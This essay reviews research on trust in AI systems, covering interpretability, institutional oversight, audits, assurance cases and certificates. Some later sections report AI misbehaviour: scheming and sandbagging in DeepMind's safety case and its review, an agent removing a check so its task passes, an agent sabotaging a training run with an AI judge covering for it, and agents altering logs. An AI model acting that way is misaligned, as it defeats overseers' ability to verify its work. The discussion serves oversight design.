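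The conclusion that people can trust a model they cannot interpret seems right. Jacovi and colleagues do not deny it, since extrinsic trust requires no view of the model's reasoning. They do say that explanation seems uniquely suited to giving general users intrinsic trust, but by their own account this can hold only for tasks those users understand. Shen's claim that running the model is necessary is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shen accepts that inspection alone can be enough for a simple model and contract, and argues only that it becomes less adequate as they grow more complex.

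The claim that running the model is sufficient is true in principle, but it hides a great deal of work. Consider a fault that affects one case in 10,000. If testers run the model on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the probability that they never meet the fault is

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

Testers would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. Someone who could see what the model had learned might find it much sooner. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing new pictures, that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon. Shen accepts that interpretation is good at finding such failures, and that it helps when data are scarce or nobody has defined the contract well. But it can also do harm. In experiments Shen cites, people put too much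 trust in models whose workings they could see, even when these performed worse, and were less able to correct the models' mistakes.

Most people affected by AI, however, can neither test a model thoroughly nor look inside it. A loan applicant may not even know that the bank uses a model, and a patient can try a mole checker on a few moles but not on 30,000. Shen proposes that developers prepare "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. Despite the name, no outside body has to issue them. Shen compares developers to lawyers who set out the evidence so that a jury can decide. The comparison works against the proposal, because a jury hears lawyers from both sides and a judge decides what they may present, while a user who gets all the evidence from the developer hears only one side.

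### The people behind the evidence

Both accounts end with a user who depends on other people's work. Jacovi and colleagues define the user as an individual person, though they think some of the theory also applies to organisations. They say that an expert's trustworthiness is a matter of trust between people, not trust in AI. They treat trust in a model's developer the same way and leave it for future work. They also say that asking whether such trust is warranted makes no clear sense, because their causal definition does not apply to people. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may still fail to keep it after catching a cold, and it is hard to say whether that person was trustworthy.

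Shen identifies three problems when one party uses an AI system on another. The user and the company each have to judge the system, and the user also has to judge the company. Trusting a system is different from trusting the party that uses it, since two countries may each be sure that the other's nuclear weapons work without trusting each other. Shen thinks regulation and openness about engineering practices will be crucial here, but does not say how they would work. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* is more specific, saying that a patient who cannot assess a system may rely on its approval by the American or European medicines regulator, if that approval is based on suitable trials.

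Philosophers disagree about whether trust is the right word for an attitude to a regulator. Hawley argued that people lose little if they think of organisations only as reliable or unreliable, and not as trustworthy. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that relying on an organisation is not the same as trusting it. For example, a corrupt politician may rely on the failings of the courts without trusting them. Bennett thinks a version of the commitment account can explain the difference, because organisations have commitments and can act on them. He also describes what people can do when a factory may be polluting their water. They can take the company's public statements at face value, read the figures it sends to the environmental regulator, or test the water themselves, if necessary by pooling money to pay for an expert. People who depend on an AI system have much the same options,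 but few of them can test the system themselves.

The causal test can be applied more widely than Jacovi and colleagues apply it. Even if it makes no sense to ask whether trust in a person is warranted, one can ask whether a patient would have trusted the mole checker less if the tool had been worse. For a patient who trusts it because a regulator approved it, that depends on whether the regulator would have rejected a worse tool and whether the patient would have heard about it. If the developer changes the tool after approval and nobody examines it again, its accuracy could fall from 90% to 60% and the patient would trust it as much as before.

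## Trust in the institutions that oversee AI

Many people affected by AI, such as job applicants whose forms an employer's software sorts, don't know that the system exists and can't decide against using it, unlike a patient who uses a mole checker because a regulator approved it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, build their account of trust around these people. By "the public" they mean ordinary citizens without much technical knowledge, who in their view are subject to AI more than they use it. They argue that such people cannot judge each system separately, so their trust has to depend on whether somebody competent is checking the systems for them.

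People cannot easily refuse AI that is already part of how banks and employers work, even if they distrust it. This gives companies less reason to improve it, so Knowles and Richards do not expect market pressure to fix the problem.

### Where the individual model breaks down

Knowles and Richards examine a model by Ehsan Toreini and colleagues, which adapts Mayer and colleagues' account of trust in organisations to AI. In this model, a person forms a belief about a system's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk of depending on it, and then acts. The results feed back into the belief, much as in Lee and See's loop between trust and reliance. Knowles and Richards assume for the sake of argument that the model describes individuals well, and ask whether a member of the public could complete each step.

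A well-founded belief about an AI system requires some understanding of how developers collected the data and trained and tested the system, and continued attention to how it behaves afterward. Few people could do this for one system, and nobody could do it for every system they encounter. People also cannot correct the belief through experience if they do not notice that AI was involved.

People need to know what a risk is before they can decide whether to accept it. A manager who hands a task to a colleague, for example, can imagine how it might go wrong. Knowles and Richards think that whether AI is good for society is a different kind of question, one that the idea of accepting a personal risk does not capture.

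The model fits worst at the stage of action. An operator who distrusted the automatic pump in Muir and Moray's simulated plant could switch to manual control, but a loan applicant cannot take over the decision in the same way. Toreini and colleagues allow that people may act as if they trust a system when they do not. Knowles and Richards reply that if people end up in the same position whatever they believe, the model does not explain why their beliefs matter. People who cannot withdraw also lack one way to punish bad conduct.

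The argument applies better to credit scoring than to chatbots, which were much less common when Knowles and Richards wrote. Someone who opens a chatbot knows it is AI, can try another, and can check some of its answers against what they already know.

### Abstract systems and their access points

Sociologists had studied a similar problem long before, because people in modern societies depend on far more strangers than they could get to know. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Anthony Giddens (1990) describes the "abstract systems" they rely on, such as money, medicine and engineering. He uses the term "faceless commitments" for the trust that laypeople place in these systems, mostly without understanding how they work.

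People seldom decide to trust abstract systems. Someone who objects to fluoride may drink bottled water or move to another area, but hardly anyone would give up piped water altogether, and nobody can opt out of all abstract systems. Giddens thinks schools help create the underlying respect for experts. Science teaching starts from knowledge that seems beyond doubt, and only pupils who study science for some time learn how much experts dispute.

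People meet the representatives of abstract systems at "access points", such as a doctor's surgery or an aircraft cabin. Giddens suggests that the calm cheerfulness of cabin crew probably reassures airline passengers as much as statistics on air safety would, even though passengers know that their safety depends mainly on people and equipment they never see. Access points can also damage trust. For example, an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may stop investing in shares entirely.

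### Symbols, norms and power

Knowles and Richards apply this to "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for organisations that build or use AI and the means of enforcing them, not the AI companies themselves. Trusting this institution means believing that it makes companies produce acceptable systems and use them responsibly, so if a company releases a harmful system, the institution has failed too.

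They take from Giddens three dimensions of an institution's structure, which are easiest to see in medicine. *Signification* covers symbols that people interpret through their knowledge of the institution. For example, people assume that someone in a white coat in a hospital is a doctor. *Legitimation* covers norms and values, which people see when somebody is punished for breaking them. Patients know that doctors must keep their secrets, and may read that a medical board has disciplined one who did not. *Domination*, a neutral term here, covers power over things and people. A hospital pharmacy controls the supply of strong drugs, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence.

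Trust depends partly on whether these dimensions support one another. Patients learn little from a white coat if anyone may wear one, and a duty of secrecy loses its authority if doctors ignore it without consequence. A board that can end careers also needs limits on its power, so that patients and doctors need not rely on its members' goodwill.

In 2021, Knowles and Richards found all three dimensions badly underdeveloped for AI. Companies and governments had published many statements of principle, but these did not explain how to put the principles into practice. Developers had begun to document their training data and test results, but mostly for internal use. Laws against discrimination already applied to AI, but were hard to enforce because a model can discriminate through data that look harmless.

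They propose external auditing as the remedy. Developers would document each system in a standard form, and auditors with technical skill and legal authority would examine the documents. The auditors would also need a collection of past decisions about particular systems, similar to case law, to help them judge new systems consistently.

### Facework

Audits affect public trust only if the public knows about them. Giddens called representatives' work at access points "facework", a term he took from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had used it for how people keep up the impression they make on others. Kroeger (2017), in *FACEWORK*, found that later writers had confused the two meanings, and offered a formal definition, under which representatives do facework when people see them using a system's rules and resources in ways that signal trustworthiness. For example, a nurse does facework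 by checking a patient's wristband before giving a drug, because the patient sees the nurse following a safety rule.

*Trusting Organizations* (Kroeger, 2012) explains how a patient's trust in a nurse might spread to the hospital. The patient has to think the nurse's conduct is typical of the role. If the patient thinks this nurse is unusually careful, the hospital gains little trust. But an incompetent representative can harm trust in an organisation even if people think this person is an exception, because they may doubt an organisation that chose someone so unsuitable.

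Knowles and Richards count legislators, regulators, and companies and their employees among the representatives of AI. The table gives their examples of what would strengthen or weaken public trust.

| Dimension | Strengthens trust | Weakens trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signification | Explaining what "trustworthy AI" means and how this relates to public concerns | Giving purely technical reasons; dwelling on conflicting definitions of fairness |
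| Legitimation | Announcing the removal of harmful systems; displaying certificates and explaining how strict the process was | Hiding untrustworthy systems; leaving companies to certify themselves |
| Domination | Stressing that people control AI and that outside auditors examine its documentation | Making grand promises about future AI; explaining a system's inner workings to the public |

It is unclear where the public would see AI being overseen. A rejected loan applicant may talk to a bank clerk, but the clerk represents the bank and may know nothing about who audits its model. Most people probably learn about the oversight of AI from the news, which does not always build trust. Knowles and Richards think the US congressional hearings on Facebook made legislators look too poorly informed to write good rules or punish companies that behaved unethically.

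People also cannot test such an institution the way they can test a single organisation. Kroeger points out that people can choose between organisations and learn about one through repeated dealings, but trust in a whole social system is more diffuse and more taken for granted. For example, a patient can change hospitals after a bad experience but cannot try out another country's AI regulation.

### Explanations for the auditor

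Knowles and Richards claim that explanations of how AI works have "no direct role" in public trust, although many researchers assume that they increase it. They even count such explanations as harmful facework, because explaining a model's inner workings to the public may imply that citizens have to understand it to protect themselves, when the institution should be protecting them. They point out that computer users do not worry about how the chips work.

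Auditors need systems they can interpret. Knowles and Richards would keep AI out of any decision if its developers could not explain to the relevant experts how it reaches its results. In Lee and See's terms, information about process still matters, but the auditor, rather than the user, now has it. Citizens need to know only that a competent person has examined the system and has the authority to act on what they find.

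Knowles and Richards conjecture that public explanations would erode trust, but they offer no data. The claim is plausible if the explanation is a lesson on neural networks, but less so if it gives the reason for a single decision. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022), a review of texts compiled by a working group of academics and industry professionals, distinguishes the users of AI from its subjects, and both from its "controllers", who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it. According to the literature it reviews, subjects care less about how a system works than about why it reached its decision. Learning what would have changed the result may help them. An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment in March can check whether she did miss it. She does not have to assess the whole model, so the explanation does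 not carry the implication that worried Knowles and Richards.

### Signs of control without control

Representatives can perform facework even if nobody controls the systems they represent. Giddens says that professionals nearly always separate what they do in front of the public from what they do out of sight, partly because their work needs concentration and partly because, for example, patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about all the mistakes on the wards. Kroeger similarly says that institutionalised trust includes rules for "being (or appearing) trustworthy". Knowles and Richards ask companies to acknowledge harmful AI publicly, which is the kind of openness that professionals usually avoid, on Giddens's account.

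The public may learn very little from even honest facework. Suppose two regulators each announce ten bans in a year. One oversees a market with 12 harmful systems and has caught 83% of them, while the other oversees a market with 200 and has caught 5%. A citizen who reads only the announcements can't tell which regulator is catching most of the harmful systems in its market. Knowles and Richards suggest that simply making clear that developers document their systems could help, since someone with the right skills could then examine them, but the public would hear the same message even if nobody read the documents.

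Knowles and Richards anticipate part of this objection. They accept certificates as good facework only if a genuine audit supports them, and they warn that companies could use documentation to whitewash AI. This separates good facework from bad in theory, but a citizen who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the audit was genuine. Knowles and Richards also argue that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That is true only if the organisation cannot win trust more easily by merely appearing trustworthy.

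Knowles and Richards's better answer is to let members of the public and their advocates challenge AI through lawsuits, which would also add to the case law. A lawsuit can expose facts that neither the company nor the regulator chose to publish. But, as Knowles and Richards note, people are less likely to sue over discrimination by AI because it is so hard to detect. Litigation therefore depends on advocates who can investigate on behalf of people who have noticed nothing wrong. These advocates need the system's documentation, including the reasons somebody judged it good enough to use. Knowles and Richards think this information serves public accountability better than a simplified account of how the model works.

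### Trust or confidence

Some theorists would say that dependence on rules and sanctions is not trust. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) says that people have confidence when they do not consider alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, as when they hire a babysitter. If things go wrong, people who had confidence blame something outside themselves, while people who trusted may regret their own choice. By this standard, most people subject to AI have confidence at best.

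Other writers distinguish trust from confidence differently. Seligman (2001), in *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, says people have confidence when they know what to expect and need trust when they do not. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Mackenzie Graham, for whom trust requires beliefs about another party's motives, values or commitments, while confidence requires only beliefs about external safeguards such as laws and professional certificates. The choice of definition can change how a case is classified. A patient who chooses a hospital for its inspection rating trusts it in Luhmann's sense, because the patient had alternatives, but has only confidence in it in Graham's sense, because the rating gives no information about the surgeons' motives.

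Lee and See's definition covers both attitudes, as long as the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Knowles and Richards could therefore call their subject "public confidence" and keep nearly all of their argument. In the 2022 review, Knowles and colleagues call the belief that laws and sanctions are enough to make AI trustworthy "deterrence-based trust".

Luhmann thinks that people who lack trust will not save or invest, whereas people who lack confidence feel alienated from a system they cannot leave. People who distrust AI but have to live with it fit the second description well. Manzini and colleagues report the view that guarantees should reduce the need for trust when people cannot know the other party's motives, especially when interests may conflict. They themselves want evidence about a system's design, its developer's practices and its outside governance, but they think some uncertainty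 about AI assistants will always remain.

Guarantees also need people to enforce them. A citizen who counts on penalties for careless developers has to believe that the regulator is willing to impose them, which is a belief about the regulator's motives. Luhmann adds that confidence can turn into trust when people gain a choice. Elections have this effect to some extent in politics, but it disappears if voters come to believe that their votes change nothing. Public challenges to AI might work the same way if people can see that some succeed.

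### Reasonable distrust of a compliant system

An honest and competent auditor may still check the wrong things. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) criticises frameworks, including the European Union's, that treat trust as something a system earns by meeting standards. An organisation can meet such standards without changing who holds power, a practice that critics call "ethics washing". Citing Ruha Benjamin's work on race and technology, the paper argues that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may rationally distrust a system even if it complies with every rule.

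For example, suppose a police force buys a face-recognition system, and an auditor correctly finds that its error rate is equally low for every ethnic group. The police then put most of the cameras in one neighbourhood. Its residents can accept the audit and still distrust the system, because the auditor never considered where the cameras should go. They may also remember how the police used earlier equipment, which is good evidence about the people who will operate the system, even if it is poor evidence about the software's accuracy. Better publicity for the audit would not address either concern.

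Amugongo and colleagues propose a different approach based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, trust is a moral relationship in which both sides accept vulnerability and responsibility. For a system that advises on antibiotics, they would have patients, clinicians and pharmacists decide together what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without delays in treatment. Communities would also help choose the data, and a committee representing everyone involved would review the system after its release.

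They have not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that they offer no way to measure the trust it is meant to produce. It also faces the problem Knowles and Richards started with. People encounter too many systems to assess each one, and they cannot attend a workshop on each one either. Most would have to depend on those who did attend, and would need some reason to trust them. Participants could still raise objections that an auditor would miss, particularly if they came from the groups with the most reason for distrust.

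Knowles and Richards agree with much of this criticism. They think the public has good reason to distrust AI while regulation is weak, and they value distrust because it draws attention to AI's failures. They also think it is fair to ask whether the AI industry's norms reflect a citizen's own values. But they largely leave the AI community to work out what "trustworthy" means and which systems should serve as precedents. In their later review with Kroeger, they note that controllers' formal criteria may not match what ordinary people mean by fairness. Lawsuits could correct some of these mismatches, but only where the law already recognises the harm.

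Auditing and participation are compatible. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), by organisers of the group Queer in AI, calls for strong and continual outside monitoring as well as participatory design and a shift of power towards people who have little of it. In the camera example, an auditor would still check the error rates, but the residents would have a say in whether and where the police used the system.

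It is also uncertain how far trust in institutions carries over to AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that researchers often assume it does, but cites work by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans sometimes increased trust in AI. Knowles and colleagues report a similar attitude among Bitcoin users, who preferred an algorithm's authority to that of conventional institutions because they distrusted the institutions. A visible regulator might not reassure people who turned to an algorithm to avoid depending on officials.

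## Assurance divided among developers, auditors and regulators

Knowles and Richards want qualified auditors to judge AI systems for the public, but an auditor rarely has all the evidence. The developer knows how it built and tested the system. A hospital or bank that uses the system may know which of its answers turned out to be wrong, and a regulator receives complaints about many similar systems. Some of this information is confidential, and most of it would mean little to a layperson, so the people who depend on the system often learn only that it passed an audit.

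The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the term "assurance" to accountancy. Assurance is distributed when several parties each hold part of the evidence and nobody, least of all the user, holds all of it. Together they may be able to justify trust that none of them could justify alone, but only if somebody combines the evidence and the user has good reason to believe the result.

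### From a claim to its evidence

Safety engineers use an assurance case to bring together a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. They call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A case covers one use of the system in one setting, and engineers are supposed to maintain it until they take the system out of service.

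Suppose the developer of a mole checker claims that it detects at least 95% of melanomas in photographs that patients take with their own phones. In a test, it detected 970 of 1,000 melanomas. This result supports the claim only if several assumptions are true, and different people hold the evidence for them.

| What has to be true | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found 97% of the melanomas in the test | Test results | Developer |
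| The diagnoses in the test were correct | Biopsy reports | Hospitals |
| The test photographs resemble the ones patients send | Samples of both | Developer and clinics |
| The app runs the version that the developer tested | Release records | Developer |
| Nothing has gone badly wrong since | Complaints and incident reports | Regulator |

An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could compare the biopsy reports with the test results and check the release records. Patients would see a line in the app store saying the tool had passed an independent audit.

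The argument needs every row of the table. If each is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so five experts can each be fairly sure of their own part while the claim as a whole remains doubtful. Somebody has to be responsible for the whole. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a matrix for this purpose, which sets out how far each party is involved at each stage of a system's life, along with questions for interviewing each of them.

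### An outside review of a real case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Citing published research and its own analysis of threats, DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm. It would have to know enough about its own circumstances, for example that it is an AI under test, and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could. DeepMind concluded from tests on simplified tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

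*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with the company. They looked for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

One defeater challenged DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, although nobody had hidden anything. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software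 placed over four million orders in 45 minutes. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose, but the CrowdStrike case still refutes the assumption as DeepMind worded it.

The reviewers asked whether DeepMind's test results were more likely if its claim was true than if it was false. A model without the dangerous abilities would do badly on the tests, but so might a model that was deliberately underperforming, or one that would do better with tools the testers had not given it. The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the tested tasks and only weak support to the claim about real use. They did not calculate a probability, partly because the tests overlapped and could share the same flaws.

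Only DeepMind could fill certain other gaps. The published case did not specify whether "the model" included tools and memory, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, or how long the conclusion would remain valid. The reviewers were not sure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, their standards may have been too strict. They judged that their method, Assurance 2.0, had worked well, but one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise it. The specific defects they found are better evidence than that judgment, since anyone can check them against the published case.

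### The limits of testing

Citing Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0 together, Barrett and colleagues also say that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision when failure could be catastrophic. Some arithmetic shows why. If a system fails at a constant rate, testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ failures per hour must run it without a failure for about

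$$n \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once they would still need 340 years, and the conditions in all that time would have to resemble real use.

Engineers gain assurance about conventional equipment partly by understanding its design. They want to know almost everything about how a critical component behaves, but they cannot know this about a machine-learned model. One response is to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers understand. If a learned model recommends doses for an insulin pump, for example, a short conventional program can refuse any dose above a fixed limit, or any dose at all when the patient's blood sugar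 is already low. An auditor could read the whole program in an afternoon. The pump might still give poor doses within the limit, but a lethal overdose would require faults in both the model and the program.

Guards work best where engineers can write down what is dangerous. No short rule identifies a melanoma, so a guard for the mole checker could do little more than send blurred photographs to a doctor. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually come from another learned system. For systems like these, the assurance case still needs direct evidence about the learned part.

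### Evidence about design, developers and oversight

Evidence about a product also does not cover the people who make it. Manzini and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for AI assistants and explain why none is enough alone.

Developers test the assistant, study how people interact with it, and monitor it after release. This can reveal that a medical assistant gives bad advice because its developers trained it on amateurs' forum posts. But developers cannot foresee every situation. For instance, two people's assistants may compete for the same concert tickets and behave in ways that neither would alone. An assistant can also work as its developer intended and still not serve its user. In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks an assistant is choosing holidays to suit their tastes, but the developer designed it to favour hotels and airlines that paid for this.

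The level of organisational practice concerns the developer's conduct. A developer can publish its commitments, set up internal review, and have a team that did not build the assistant test it. People have reason to doubt evidence that a company produces about itself, and Manzini and colleagues give the tobacco industry and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as examples. Developers may also have good reasons to keep some information secret. No single developer, however open, can deal with effects such as the loss of jobs across an economy.

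In third-party governance, regulators, auditors and professional bodies, which Manzini and colleagues call "custodians of public trust", check that the developer's own monitoring works and give users a way to seek redress. They may find it hard to decide who is responsible when one company trains the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant. The company that trained the model cannot anticipate every use, and the company that sells the assistant may be unable to inspect the model.

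All six authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which gives some weight to their admission that a developer's own evidence is not enough. But they probably make the levels look more separate than they are. Most evidence about design comes from the developer, so a dishonest developer can corrupt the evidence at two levels. An outside auditor who relies on the developer's test results may unknowingly repeat the same false information.

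### Keeping the proposer and the approver apart

The same problem arises inside a system when an AI agent acts on its own. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could complete its task by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem, but either change would invalidate the scientific results.

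A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would know that discovery could end a career. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". DeBardeleben largely accepts the objection that nobody punishes autopilots either, and that the law holds their makers and operators responsible, but points out that liability comes after the failure. Preventing the failure requires the organisation to turn its responsibility into controls that work before the agent acts.

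DeBardeleben calls trust in these controls "structural trust". The process that proposes an action is never its only approver and auditor. In the example, one process proposes a change to the simulation. A critic reviews the proposal and the diagnostic evidence, and a gate holds back sensitive changes until someone approves them. Another component carries out approved changes in a restricted workspace, where people can undo them. An auditor later reads the whole record for patterns that no single step would reveal, such as an agent gradually gaining authority.

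Adding another AI model does not necessarily add a check. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that read the record did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection. A useful reviewer needs different information, a different task or a different design. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a similar risk with an agent that repairs software, writes the tests for the repair and certifies that it passed. Dykstra would use pre-existing tests that the agent cannot change.

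DeBardeleben says that this arrangement reduces risk but does not prove that a system is trustworthy, and presents no experiment in which it prevented harm. An attacker who controls a tool shared by all the components could defeat several at once. Still, separating these roles is an old practice in engineering and finance, and it gives an outside auditor something definite to inspect.

### What a certificate is worth

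Most users will see only a certificate, not this evidence. How much the certificate should change their minds depends on the auditor, as a hypothetical calculation shows.

Suppose that before any audit, a user thinks there is a 0.70 probability that a system keeps its contract. Call such a system good, and any other system bad. The auditor passes 95% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is good becomes

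$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.20} \approx 0.92$$

A lenient auditor who also passes 95% of good systems, but passes 80% of bad ones, gives

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

which is hardly better than no audit. The table adds what happens when two strict auditors both pass the system.

| Evidence | Probability that the system is good |
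|---|---|
| No audit | 0.70 |
| A pass from the lenient auditor | 0.73 |
| A pass from one strict auditor | 0.92 |
| Passes from two strict auditors, one copying the other | 0.92 |
| Passes from two strict auditors with some of the same blind spots | 0.95 |
| Passes from two strict, independent auditors | 0.98 |

For auditors with shared blind spots, the calculation assumes that a bad system that gets past one has a 50% chance of getting past the other, instead of 20%. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and two audits that use the same test set may provide little more assurance than one.

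Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and the calculation also shows how this can happen through a certificate. Suppose a user trusts any certified system. If a good system had been bad instead, its chance of passing the strict auditor would have been 20% rather than 95%, so the user would probably not have trusted it. With the lenient auditor, the chance would have fallen only to 80%, so the user would most likely have trusted it anyway. The user behaves the same way in both cases, so how far the trust is warranted depends only on the auditor's conduct.

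Users therefore have to calibrate their trust in the auditor. A user who mistakes the lenient auditor for the strict one will put the probability that a passed system is good at 0.92 when it is 0.73. A user who thinks the two auditors are equally likely should put it at about 0.82. Published pass rates are of limited help in telling the auditors apart, because they also depend on how many of the examined systems are good. The strict auditor would pass 72.5% of systems like these and the lenient one 90.5%, but a strict auditor would also pass 90.5% if 94% of the systems it examined were good.

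An auditor may also be strict about some faults and miss others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditors could have noticed.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the company's own statements, usually over a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment |
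| 2 | Mainly evidence they gather themselves over months | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample |
| 3 | Full access to information, with monitoring over years | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Neither of the top two was feasible when they wrote in January 2026. The difference between the levels matters most when a developer might be lying. An auditor who takes the company's word for everything may catch careless developers but pass every dishonest one, so the certificate is no evidence that a developer is honest.

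### Who audits the auditor

If users cannot judge an auditor, someone else has to, and that person's judgment must be checked too. The usual answer is to make auditing a profession. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular tests of auditors' competence, public registers, peer review, and a complaints process that can remove auditors from the register. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

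These proposals add another level without ending the regress, but the work gets easier at each level. An overseer does not have to repeat every audit. Suppose a careless auditor has passed 30 bad systems, and the overseer picks one audit in ten at random and repeats it thoroughly enough to find any fault. The chance of catching at least one of the 30 is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

The overseer could also slip systems with known faults into the auditor's workload to measure the share of bad systems that the auditor passes. Users need this number most, and pass rates do not show it.

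Overseers can be careless too, and nobody can keep adding overseers to check them forever. In practice, the checking has to end with people who have their own reasons to look for mistakes, such as journalists, rival auditors, employees who report misconduct, and injured people who sue. They can do this only if audits leave a record they can obtain. Barrett and colleagues could find faults in DeepMind's safety case because DeepMind had published it.

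### Auditors paid by the companies they examine

An auditor who earns its living from developers has a reason to be lenient, because a developer can take its business elsewhere. Developers can benefit from this even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer with a bad system may approach five strict, independent auditors and publish only a favourable result. Each has a 20% chance of passing the system, so the chance that at least one will do so is

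$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If every developer did this, a published pass would raise the user's probability from 0.70 to only about 0.78, instead of 0.92.

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers, for standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. At level 2, auditors would also have to avoid depending on a few clients, and at level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. Disclosure is the easiest measure to introduce, but it leaves auditors with an incentive to favour the developer, which users must then allow for. Paying auditors from another source removes that incentive more directly. It does not help if the developer can still choose the auditor or suppress the report, so developers should also have to announce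 an audit before it begins. The public would then notice if no result appeared.

### Certificates that outlive the system

An auditor examines one version of a system, and the developer may replace it the following week. Suppose a system has just passed the strict audit, so that the probability that it is good is 0.92. Each later update has a 5% chance of breaking a good system, and no update repairs a bad one. After five updates without a new audit, the probability is

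$$0.92 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.71$$

or about what it was before the audit, and after ten updates it is 0.55. The certificate still looks the same.

Some developers are trying to change what the certificate depends on. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer whose safety case depends on a model lacking situational awareness may also be working to increase that awareness, because it makes the product more useful. They want safety cases to specify what behaviour would invalidate them.

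The best available answer is to give a certificate conditions as well as a date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as management once or twice a year, hold a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to notice that an earlier conclusion no longer applies. Auditors could test this by changing a setting or removing some monitoring data and timing how long the organisation takes to notice.

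In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose replacing fixed certificates with a rating that changes as new evidence arrives. They link each legal duty to a claim, each claim to the controls that support it, and each control to test results or logs, so if a control fails, any claim it supports fails too. In their comparison, thirteen existing frameworks relied too heavily on documents and lacked automation. Their own framework scored well, but on a scale they had devised.

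Unlike human auditors, automatic monitoring can keep up with software. But it covers only what somebody thought to measure, and Dykstra warns that AI agents may be able to alter the logs and tests that people use to check them. Someone other than the developer therefore has to control the monitoring, or at least be able to tell when it has changed.

### Compliance and confidence

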